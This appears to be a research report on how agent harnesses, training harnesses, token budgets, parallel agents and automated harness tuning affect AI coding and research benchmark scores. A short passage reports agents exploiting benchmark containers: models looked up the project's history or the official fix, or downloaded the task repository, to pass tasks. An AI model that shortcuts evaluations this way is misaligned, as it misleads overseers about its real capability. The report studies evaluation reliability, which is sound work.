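In the best-known result in favour of native harnesses, which Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard harness. Different testers produced the two scores, and later runs suggest that the harness explains only part of the gap.

The lower score comes from Scale AI, which created the benchmark. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists the score as 45.89% ± 3.6 points. Scale used SWE-agent, a generic research harness, with a 250-turn limit and no cost limit. Zhang and colleagues took the comparison from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Quesma (2026) lists the Claude Code score among self-reported results. Nobody appears to have run both harnesses under the same protocol for these scores.

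Augment Code, which sells a competing agent called Auggie, later ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on the same 731 tasks and reported a score of 49.75% (Joobandi 2026, *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*). That score would reduce Claude Code's lead over SWE-agent from 9.5 points to 3.9. Augment Code had a commercial reason to prefer a low score for Claude Code, and it took SWE-agent's score from Scale rather than rerunning it. Still, its result suggests that 55.4% is at the high end of what Claude Code could achieve.

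SWE-agent was also a fairly weak baseline. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, a generic harness whose only tool is the command line. The model scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than Anthropic's 53.4%. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) describes another research harness, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 43.6% in SWE-agent to 52.7%, a gain of 9.1 points that is nearly as large as the one credited to Claude Code.

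CAIS found a clearer advantage for the native harness when it ran GPT models in both Codex and Terminus-2. The table combines CAIS's results with scores from Scale, Augment Code and Morph. "Outside run" means someone other than the model's developer tested the native harness.

| Model | Generic harness | Native harness, outside run | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SWE-agent), 51.4% (Terminus-2) | 49.8% | 51.6%, 55.4% |
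| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% (mini-SWE-agent), 56.7% (Terminus-2) | No run | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 41.0% (SWE-agent) | 46.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (Terminus-2), 59.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Codex beat Terminus-2 by 4 points with GPT-5.4 and by 12 to 15 points with the two smaller models. The gaps for the smaller models are too large to attribute to chance, so users of those models had good reason to choose Codex over a bare terminal. GPT-5.4 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex, but Scale ran the mini-SWE-agent test and CAIS ran the Codex one. GPT-5.4's scores in Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent also differ by 8.6 points, even though both harnesses rely on the command line. The testers' methods may therefore matter as much as the choice between a native and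 a generic harness.

The tests differed in one important way, which was whether agents could look up the answer. The benchmark's containers originally included each project's full history, and sometimes the official fix. Morph cites a report that Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent exploited this history in 21% of 100 tasks. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but self-reported scores may come from runs without these precautions. Claude Code is also vulnerable. When Dan and colleagues allowed network access, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs.

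Dan and colleagues found that in 119 of the tasks they repaired, the tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. A harness could gain points on such a task if its agent guessed the expected name or format. The benchmark's second version fixes these faults, but Opus 5 already solves 99.4% of it in Claude Code, which leaves a generic harness almost no room to do better.

### What published scores suggest about internal harnesses

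The controlled comparisons used only native harnesses that outsiders can run, so they would miss any advantage that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic might get from internal ones. Developers' published scores provide a rough check, because *Confucius Code Agent* describes the harnesses behind Anthropic's Opus 4.5 score and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score as proprietary. If those harnesses were much better than public ones, outsiders should struggle to reproduce the scores.

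For Claude, the developer's own harness showed no advantage over a generic one. Using a harness with no special tools, CAIS matched Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5 and beat its score for Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, CAIS's runs in Codex differed from the published scores by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The gap was larger for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose published score is 10 points above Augment Code's run in Codex. A better harness at OpenAI could explain that gap, but so could a higher reasoning setting, a larger budget or more careful tuning.

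This check covers only work that fits in a benchmark. OpenAI's in-house data agent helps staff find the right internal data, but SWE-Bench Pro doesn't test that, because each task comes in a closed container with a single codebase and no company records to search. An internal harness built around a company's data systems could save researchers a lot of time and still score no higher than Codex on the benchmark.

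## Does a model work best in the harness it was trained in?

A private harness could also matter during training, before the model is released. Developers now train models by having them work as agents, and a model that learns to use one harness's tools may be less skilled with another's. Outsiders benefit if the training harness is the public product, but if it is private, they could lose some performance that no open-source copy of the harness would restore. Experiments on small open models show that models do specialise in this way, sometimes strongly, and that developers can avoid most of the effect by training in several harnesses.

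### How training can tie a skill to a harness

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times through a harness, and a program such as a set of tests scores each attempt. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, compares each attempt with the others:

$$\text{advantage of attempt } i = \frac{\text{score}_i - \text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

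If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, and whatever it wrote in the failures less likely. The text that becomes more likely includes good decisions, such as running the tests before finishing, as well as the exact name of the editing tool and the format of its arguments.

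Some of what a model learns in one harness should carry over to others. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model trained in OpenHands reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6% before training. That habit is useful in any harness where the agent can read files. Other habits are useful only in some harnesses. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that after reinforcement learning its model used dedicated tools more and the general shell less, with shell calls falling from 22.6% to 13.9% of all calls. The model can't act on that preference in a harness that offers only a shell.

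### Training one model in four harnesses

Commercial harnesses are awkward to train in because training software is normally designed to control the agent loop. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by placing a proxy between an unmodified harness and the model. The harness sends requests as if to its usual provider, and the proxy forwards them to the model in training and records the exact tokens the model produces. This works even if the harness's code is closed.

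The team trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, each in one harness and on the same 293 coding tasks. The team then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in its training harness.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

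The untrained model could fix software, since it solved about a third of the tasks in Qwen Code and Pi. It almost always failed in Codex, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Codex's unfamiliar tool formats, context handling and way of submitting a fix. Most of the 22.6-point gain from training in Codex therefore came from catching up to the model's existing scores in the other two harnesses. Even after training, the copy trained in Codex scored 8 points lower there than the untrained model did in Qwen Code.

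The model may have gained little in Qwen Code because it already suited that harness, which its own developer, Alibaba, makes. But the untrained model did almost as well in Pi, a third-party harness, and then improved more there. Nobody tested the trained copies in each other's harnesses, so it is also unclear whether the Codex copy learned only to use Codex or became better at coding in general.

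A larger model depended less on the harness before training. Du and colleagues ran similar training with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which initially scored between 57.2% and 64.0% in OpenCode, Claude Code and OpenHands. Training raised its scores by 5.8 to 9.4 points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst harness from 6.8 points to 3.8. The experiment didn't include Codex, so the comparison with the smaller model is only approximate.

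### When a trained model moves to another harness

A model may score lower in a new harness simply because that harness is worse. To separate this from specialisation, one can compare a model trained in a single "home" harness with a copy trained in several:

$$\text{specialisation} = (\text{home} - \text{away})_{\text{one harness}} - (\text{home} - \text{away})_{\text{several harnesses}}$$

If the away harness is just worse, both copies should lose about the same amount there, and the result will be near zero.

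Two studies compared a model trained in one harness with a copy trained in several. Yu and colleagues trained one copy in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The tasks were everyday office jobs such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of a harness's system prompt, tools, observations, context management and workflow, which can be combined into 243 harnesses. They trained one copy of a model in the basic harness and another in a balanced set of 18. They then tested both copies in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, none of which had been used to train either copy.

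| Study | Away harness | Loss after training in one harness | Loss after training in several | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Codex | 29.2 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| | OpenClaw | 31.3 | 27.6 | 3.7 |
| Bai and colleagues | Unseen combinations | 11.7 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| | Claude Code | 13.8 | 10.0 | 3.8 |

The result for the unseen combinations is the clearest. The copy trained in one harness scored 59.8 in that harness and 48.1 in the unseen combinations, while the copy trained in 18 scored 59.6 and 58.6. Nearly all of the first copy's drop therefore came from narrow training, and broader training lowered the score in the original harness by only 0.2 points. The figure for Claude Code may be too low, because neither copy had trained in it and both could have lacked skills required to use it.

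Training a model in one harness can also improve its scores in others. The copy that Yu and colleagues trained only in ZeroClaw improved by 13.5 points there, 4.6 in Codex and 3.3 in OpenClaw. The relative gains were closer, at 42%, 38% and 29%, because the untrained model scored much lower in Codex and OpenClaw than in ZeroClaw. A copy trained in all three harnesses scored 32.5 in Codex, nearly double the ZeroClaw-only copy's 16.8.

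Results for a finished model are less clear. Du and colleagues compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev with the model its developers had started from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the harness its developers report, 4.2 points higher in OpenCode and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Because it also improved in OpenCode, the results don't clearly show specialisation to Claude Code. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, differences this small could partly be chance.

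A model can also learn too little from training for specialisation to matter. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four harnesses. Two versions of the method raised its average score in those harnesses by only 0.5 and 0.8 points, with no significant gain in a fifth. The average score ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The choice of harness affected scores much more than the training did, but the model learned so little that the results can't show much about whether its new skills would transfer.

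### When the tools change

A harness can also change after training, for example when its developer renames or merges tools. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested this with small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They trained the models in three harnesses:

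- The *minimal* harness gives a one-line description of each tool.
- The *middle* harness also lists the tools that would work at each step.
- The *full* harness adds detailed tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

They then merged the 13 tools into five but kept the tasks the same. To walk to a drawer, for instance, the model now had to call a general "ReceptacleControl" tool and select "navigate_to" as the action, instead of calling "Go". The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed after training with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives credit for individual steps.

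| Harness | Fall in success rate after the change | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| Middle | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Full | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

Many of the invalid calls were close to the right idea, such as calls to an invented "GoTo" tool that existed in neither the old set nor the new one. Training with ordinary GRPO in the minimal harness made the model worse at using the new tools. It solved only 2.7% of tasks after the change, while the same model with no training solved 13.5%.

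The full harness's advantage doesn't come purely from training, because Kim and colleagues also tested each model with the same amount of help it had during training. A model trained in the full harness could therefore read detailed descriptions of the new tools during the test. To find out whether help at test time was enough, they trained models in the minimal harness and added the better one afterwards, this time without changing the tools. The larger model trained with GRPO scored 20.7 to 22.5 points higher when it trained in the better harness from the start than when that harness was added afterwards. After extra training with 20% of the original training budget, a smaller model's score in the full harness rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a copy that had trained there throughout.

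If large commercial models behaved like this, outsiders would get only part of the value of a better harness, since they can't retrain the model to use it. But larger models often use new tools without any training, as Qwen3.7-Max did when researchers gave it a profiler. The middle and full harnesses also got their list of valid actions from the simulator, which can list every possible move, and a real coding project has no such list.

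### Claude inside and outside Anthropic's framework

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model, on tasks that require an agent to read a lot of material. In one task, the agent has to find exam details in emails and on a course website, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The results below are for tasks with about 128,000 tokens of material.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
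|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 34.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent framework | 26.7% |
| Programmatic tool calling, researchers' version | 40.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling, Anthropic's version | 49.3% |

The model did worse in Anthropic's framework than in a plain loop. Zeng and colleagues found that the framework encouraged the model to start many subagents, and the model sometimes didn't give them the tools they needed. After using much of its context this way, the model had to do the work itself and occasionally made up details. A developer's own framework can therefore cause its model to make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

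Programmatic tool calling lets the model write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, so long intermediate outputs never enter the context window. Anthropic hasn't published the details of its version. Zeng and colleagues think Anthropic's version probably beat theirs because it is closer to the harness Claude was trained in.

Anthropic's version may match Claude's training, but it could also just be better software. The lead amounts to about seven tasks out of 75, and three models from other companies also improved with the researchers' version, though it wasn't designed by their own developers. GPT-5.2 rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 21.3% to 30.7%. Running GPT-5.2 with Anthropic's version would help settle the question. If it gained as much as Claude from the switch, a match with Claude's training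 would be an unlikely explanation. Either way, Anthropic offers the feature to its customers, so any benefit is already public.

### What developers say about training harnesses

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, makes the clearest case from a developer for training in varied harnesses. It warns that training in one harness may tie a model's strategies to that harness. Xiaomi trains in many "mini-harnesses", which it builds by changing the prompt, tools and context management of one minimal agent loop. It avoids relying on production harnesses because they contain many safeguards and instructions, and their parts are hard to vary separately.

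Moonshot AI also varied the harness when it trained Kimi K3, according to Le and colleagues. Kimi still made malformed edits in OpenHands. Varying the harness in training can also hurt performance on some tasks. In *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), adding Claude Code to a small model's training lowered its average score in the original harness from 49.0% to 46.7% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, but slightly raised its score on coding tasks.

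The engineer cited by Willison said that OpenAI trains its Codex models for the public Codex harness. If so, customers who run such a model in Codex should get whatever advantage this training provides. The advantage doesn't appear to be decisive, since Li and colleagues found mixed results for native pairings.

### How strong is the case for a private advantage?

The case that developers gain a private advantage from their training harnesses is weak for now. Small models can become dependent on the harness they were trained in, but a developer would gain a private advantage only if it trained in a harness that differs from its public one in ways the model can't easily adapt to. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this. A company that sells agents also has good reason to make its models work well in the product customers use, and the results from Bai and colleagues suggest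 that it can do so without losing much performance elsewhere.

A model could still depend on its training harness in ways that public tests don't detect. For example, a developer might train it with internal research tools that never reach customers, and the model might use those tools unusually well. Such habits could sometimes be visible in logs, as when Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a tool that Goose lacks. A user could then add a tool with the expected name and format, but this wouldn't recreate a whole private research system.

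A developer could test for a private advantage directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same budget, one in its internal harness and one in its public harness, and then running both copies in both harnesses. If performance fell much more for the internally trained copy than for the other when moved from the internal harness to the public one, customers would be missing performance that a better public harness alone might not restore.

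Outsiders can run the same kind of test on open models. Testing each of the four copies from the *Polar* experiment in all four harnesses would give 16 scores and show how much of the 22.6-point gain in Codex carries over to the other three harnesses. With closed models, because Codex's code is public, outsiders could rename its tools without changing what they do and rerun a benchmark. A large drop in the score would show that the model depends on the familiar names, but not that OpenAI's staff have a harness that suits it better.

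## How much do token budgets, parallel agents and tuning add?

An AI company can also pay for better results from a model it already has by letting an agent run longer, running many agents at once, or searching for a better harness. Each of these helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Outsiders can do the same with public tools, so their main obstacle is cost.

### Longer runs

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how scores rise with the token budget. They ran six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple ReAct harness. The harness summarised old material when the context window filled up, and it let an agent keep working after submitting an answer and then submit another. The table compares results at typical evaluation budgets with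 results at much larger ones. Its last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
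| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench had mostly levelled off at the typical budget. Similarly, METR found that giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon. On Terminal-Bench 2, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and scores appear to level off only because the budget rose by just about a third. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

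Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets. They solved harder tasks more consistently, but they weren't always more efficient with tokens. A developer with an unreleased model may therefore gain more from a large token budget than a customer would from the same budget on an older model.

Extra tokens also help more when the agent gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates the benefit to a researcher who can't tell which answer is correct, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct.

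### When more spending stops paying

METR (2026) measured how agents' progress depends on the dollars spent, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem fairly close to real AI research. Contributors to the speedrun compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and METR started its agents from a record of about 86 seconds. METR estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person given the same money would make equal progress. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

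METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements, but their returns diminished faster than a person's.

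METR thinks its harness was wasteful and that a better one would have cut costs significantly, but doubts it would have raised the largest speedup the agents found. These are preliminary results from July for agents working alone, and a person and an agent working together might do better than either alone.

### A $9 game and a $200 game

The two game-building runs described earlier, a single agent for $9 and a fuller harness for $200, differed in both harness and budget. In Anthropic's original account, an engineer used a one-sentence prompt to ask Claude Opus 4.5 for a retro video game maker. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls.

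The fuller harness used three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, and a generator built them in ten stages. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back a list of bugs. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one agreement had 27 criteria. The $200 therefore paid partly for a more ambitious product and partly for testing. The resulting game worked, although the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

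The harness also took staff time. At first the evaluator found real problems but approved the work anyway, so the engineer spent several rounds comparing its judgements with their own and rewriting its prompt. An outsider could have done the same work, because the engineer built the harness on Anthropic's public Agent SDK.

Claude Opus 4.6 soon made some of the harness unnecessary. The engineer stopped dividing the work into stages, since the new model could keep a long build coherent without them. The evaluator now checked the work once, at the end, and was worth using only on tasks that the model couldn't yet do reliably alone.

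### Many agents at once

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same task and keep the best answer. The agents don't need to communicate, but someone or something has to recognise which answer is best. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

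On software and mathematics tasks, ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets, because each agent needs a lot of tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

When agents share one large problem, the harness also has to divide up the work, pass useful results between agents and catch errors before other agents build on them. The game harness did this with shared files that one agent wrote and another read and answered. Coordination failed in Anthropic's own framework when Claude started subagents without giving them the tools they needed.

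The largest publicly described run of this kind produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that speeds in them can grow without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run worked:

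1. On September 1, staff set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem and several others. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.
2. Agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in around 50 hours.
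4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
5. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and used them to guide the agents' next steps.

The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and checking a version that a computer can verify. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

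The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking to each other.

OpenAI's account covers the groups of agents, their tools and how staff steered them. It doesn't include the harness's code, or explain how agents found the messages relevant to them or how the group checked partial results. Outsiders could copy the general plan and use Codex, the public tool that pooled the ideas, but not the model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

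The run also can't show how much the 10,000 agents added, because staff switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through and OpenAI doesn't report an attempt at the same problem with fewer agents. The result for fluids without viscosity took only about a hundredth as many agents, which suggests that the model mattered a great deal.

### How agents search for a better harness

Engineers usually tune a harness by reading logs, finding a common mistake and changing the code to prevent it. Agents can now do this work as well. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the job to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The model that uses the harness stays fixed, and the search changes only the code around it:

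1. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of practice tasks. It saves each one's code, scores and full logs in a folder.
2. Claude Code looks through the folders, works out why runs failed and writes new harnesses.
3. The system checks that the new harnesses run, tests them on the practice tasks and saves the results.
4. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, the researchers test the best ones on tasks that played no part in the search.

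One test of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once, so Claude Code searches them with ordinary file commands. Access to the logs greatly improved the results in a test on sorting text into categories. The best harness reached 56.7% accuracy when Claude Code could read the logs, compared with 41.3% when it had only the earlier code and scores, and 38.7% when it had those plus written summaries.

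Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a similar system, AHE, which adds a prediction to every change. AHE starts from a harness whose only tool is the shell. Each round has four main steps:

1. An agent attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, at least twice each.
2. From the second round on, the system compares the previous round's predictions with the new results and undoes changes that didn't work.
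3. A second agent reads the logs and reports on why each task succeeded or failed.
4. A third agent edits the prompt, tools, memory or other parts of the harness. For each edit, it records which tasks should improve and which might get worse.

GPT-5.4 filled all three roles. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks. Codex scored 71.9% in the same comparison.

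Most of the improvement came from code and stored lessons. Adding only the new memory to the original harness raised the score to 75.3%, and adding only the new tools raised it to 73.0%. The new system prompt on its own lowered it to 67.4%. The agent predicted about half of the tasks that improved after its edits, but only 11% of those that got worse.

### Do the gains carry over?

AHE's 77.0% probably overstates the improvement, because Lin and colleagues tuned and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks and reported the best of ten rounds. The best of several noisy scores usually includes some luck. AHE also begins by gathering ideas from outside sources, which, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), include harnesses that other people have already tuned for the benchmark. That paper's tests leave out this step, so that any gain has to come from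 the search.

Lin and colleagues then ran the finished harness with other models and on another benchmark, without further tuning.

| Model | Benchmark | Original harness | Tuned harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, used for tuning | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
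| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4, used for tuning | SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.4 |

The gains carried over to other models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness contains general engineering experience, but the other models attempted the same 89 tasks, and the harness's memory holds 12 lessons drawn from those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only two tasks out of 500, although the tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens. Even GPT-5.4 gained just 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when its reasoning setting was lower or higher than the one used for tuning.

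Meta-Harness has better evidence that its gains carry over to new tasks, because Lee and colleagues kept the test tasks separate from those used in the search. Its text-classification harness scored 48.6% on the test tasks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier design. In mathematics, a single harness raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search hadn't used.

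A company may want its internal harness to fit particular tasks closely, even though such a fit is a flaw in a benchmark result. OpenAI or an outside group could run such a search on its own research code.

Such a search is affordable. Ten rounds of 89 tasks, with two attempts at each, make 1,780 runs. GPT-6 Astra in Codex cost about $4.60 per task on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. At that price, the runs would total about $8,200, plus the tokens for reading logs and editing. The group would also need a set of tasks that a program can score, and assembling one could take more effort than the search.

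Other researchers have reused Meta-Harness. *HERO* (2026) reports running the public Meta-Harness code with GPT-5 in Codex for 4 to 11 rounds per benchmark. *WHALE* (2026) combines the search with training the model's weights, which outsiders can do only with open models.

### What OpenAI's token budget would cost an outsider

Matching the $2,400 a day that OpenAI reported for its median researcher would cost far more than one search for a better harness. Over 230 working days, it comes to

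$$2{,}400 \times 230 = 552{,}000 \text{ dollars a year}.$$

At the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled labour, a researcher working eight hours on each of those days would cost $276,000, half as much as the tokens. A nonprofit with ten researchers would need about $5.5 million a year for tokens.

Few university groups could afford this. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a major grant for early-career professors, has typically provided at least $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. A professor who spent a grant of that size entirely on tokens could match the token spending of OpenAI's median researcher for about 33 working days a year.

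These figures also leave out the cost of computing power for experiments. In most of METR's speedrun attempts, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. At 80%, a researcher who used $552,000 of tokens would need another $2.2 million for experiments. That is probably too high for most research, because METR's agents had constant access to four servers of H100 chips and ran many wasteful experiments, and some research tasks need no experiments.

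The $552,000 is at list prices, so OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. But the tokens aren't free to OpenAI, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. Outsiders can spend less by using cheaper models, though they may lose some performance.

The annual figure assumes that spending stays at October's level, but it may not. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that researchers' use of agents, measured at list prices, had recently grown rapidly. One more doubling would raise the median above $1.1 million a year. The heaviest users would spend $5.3 million a year at the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen reports for them.

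An outside group can use the same methods without matching these totals. The 1,780 runs in a search like AHE's would cost about as much as the tokens OpenAI's median researcher uses in three and a half days, and the group could keep using the resulting harness until a new model made it outdated.

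## Do these findings hold for AI research tasks?

Software and terminal tasks make up only part of AI research, so results from them may not apply to the rest. A smaller group of studies tests agents on tasks closer to real research, in which they improve the software that serves models, rerun or rebuild published experiments, or try to discover something new. Developers' own harnesses show no consistent lead on these tasks either. But the gaps between harnesses are sometimes much larger than on ordinary coding, and a harness that helps one model can make another perform much worse.

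### Serving models to users

Udinmwen reports that, by OpenAI's own count, agents inside the company succeeded at only 25% of inference coding, which is writing code for serving models. The best models do much better on *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of similar work, but the two rates aren't comparable because the tasks differ. *SWE-Serve* contains 53 tasks based on recent changes to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In one task, the agent adds support for a version of Google's Gemma 4 that sends each piece of text through eight of its 128 specialised sub-networks. Hidden tests then start a live server and send it text and images.

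The team ran most of its tests in mini-SWE-agent. It then reran the two best models, at their highest reasoning settings, in their native harnesses. Each pairing of model and harness made 159 attempts, three per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native harness | Extra attempts solved in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) | 9 |

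Both native harnesses also cost more per task, although they finished sooner. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to mean much, and the one for Opus 5 is a little more convincing but comes from only 53 tasks.

All the harnesses had 210 minutes per task, but only mini-SWE-agent also had a limit of 350 steps. The step limit should have favoured the native harnesses, so it can't explain their lower scores. It probably made little difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 63 steps in mini-SWE-agent and Opus 5 averaged 134. Across all 11 models in the main comparison, only 27 of 1,749 attempts failed because they ran out of steps.

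The reasoning setting mattered far more than the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in mini-SWE-agent rose from 40.9% at the lowest setting to 75.5% at the highest. Opus 5's score rose from 60.4% to 75.5%, but going from "high" to "max" added only two points and raised the cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40. A company whose staff routinely use the highest setting could see much better results than customers who use lower settings with the same model and harness.

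A harness might help to prevent many of the failures. For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests include a live server. The agents' code passed every test in 45.9% of attempts on these tasks, and would have passed in 69.4% without the live-server tests. On the Gemma 4 task, 16 of 33 attempts passed everything except those tests. An agent can start a server and try it before finishing, and a harness could make this a routine step, but Williams and colleagues didn't test this. They also left out work that needs several GPUs at once, which is common at large AI companies and could depend more on internal tools.

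### Rerunning published research

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. It has 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, with only the project's README file for instructions.

The benchmark's creators compared AutoGPT, a general harness, with CORE-Agent, a version of it they had adapted to these tasks. Gertler and colleagues note that GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks with AutoGPT and 21.5% with CORE-Agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later used a CORE-Agent built with a different software library and replaced AutoGPT with its team's own generalist harness.

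| Model | General harness | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 21.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.6% | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 33% | 47% |
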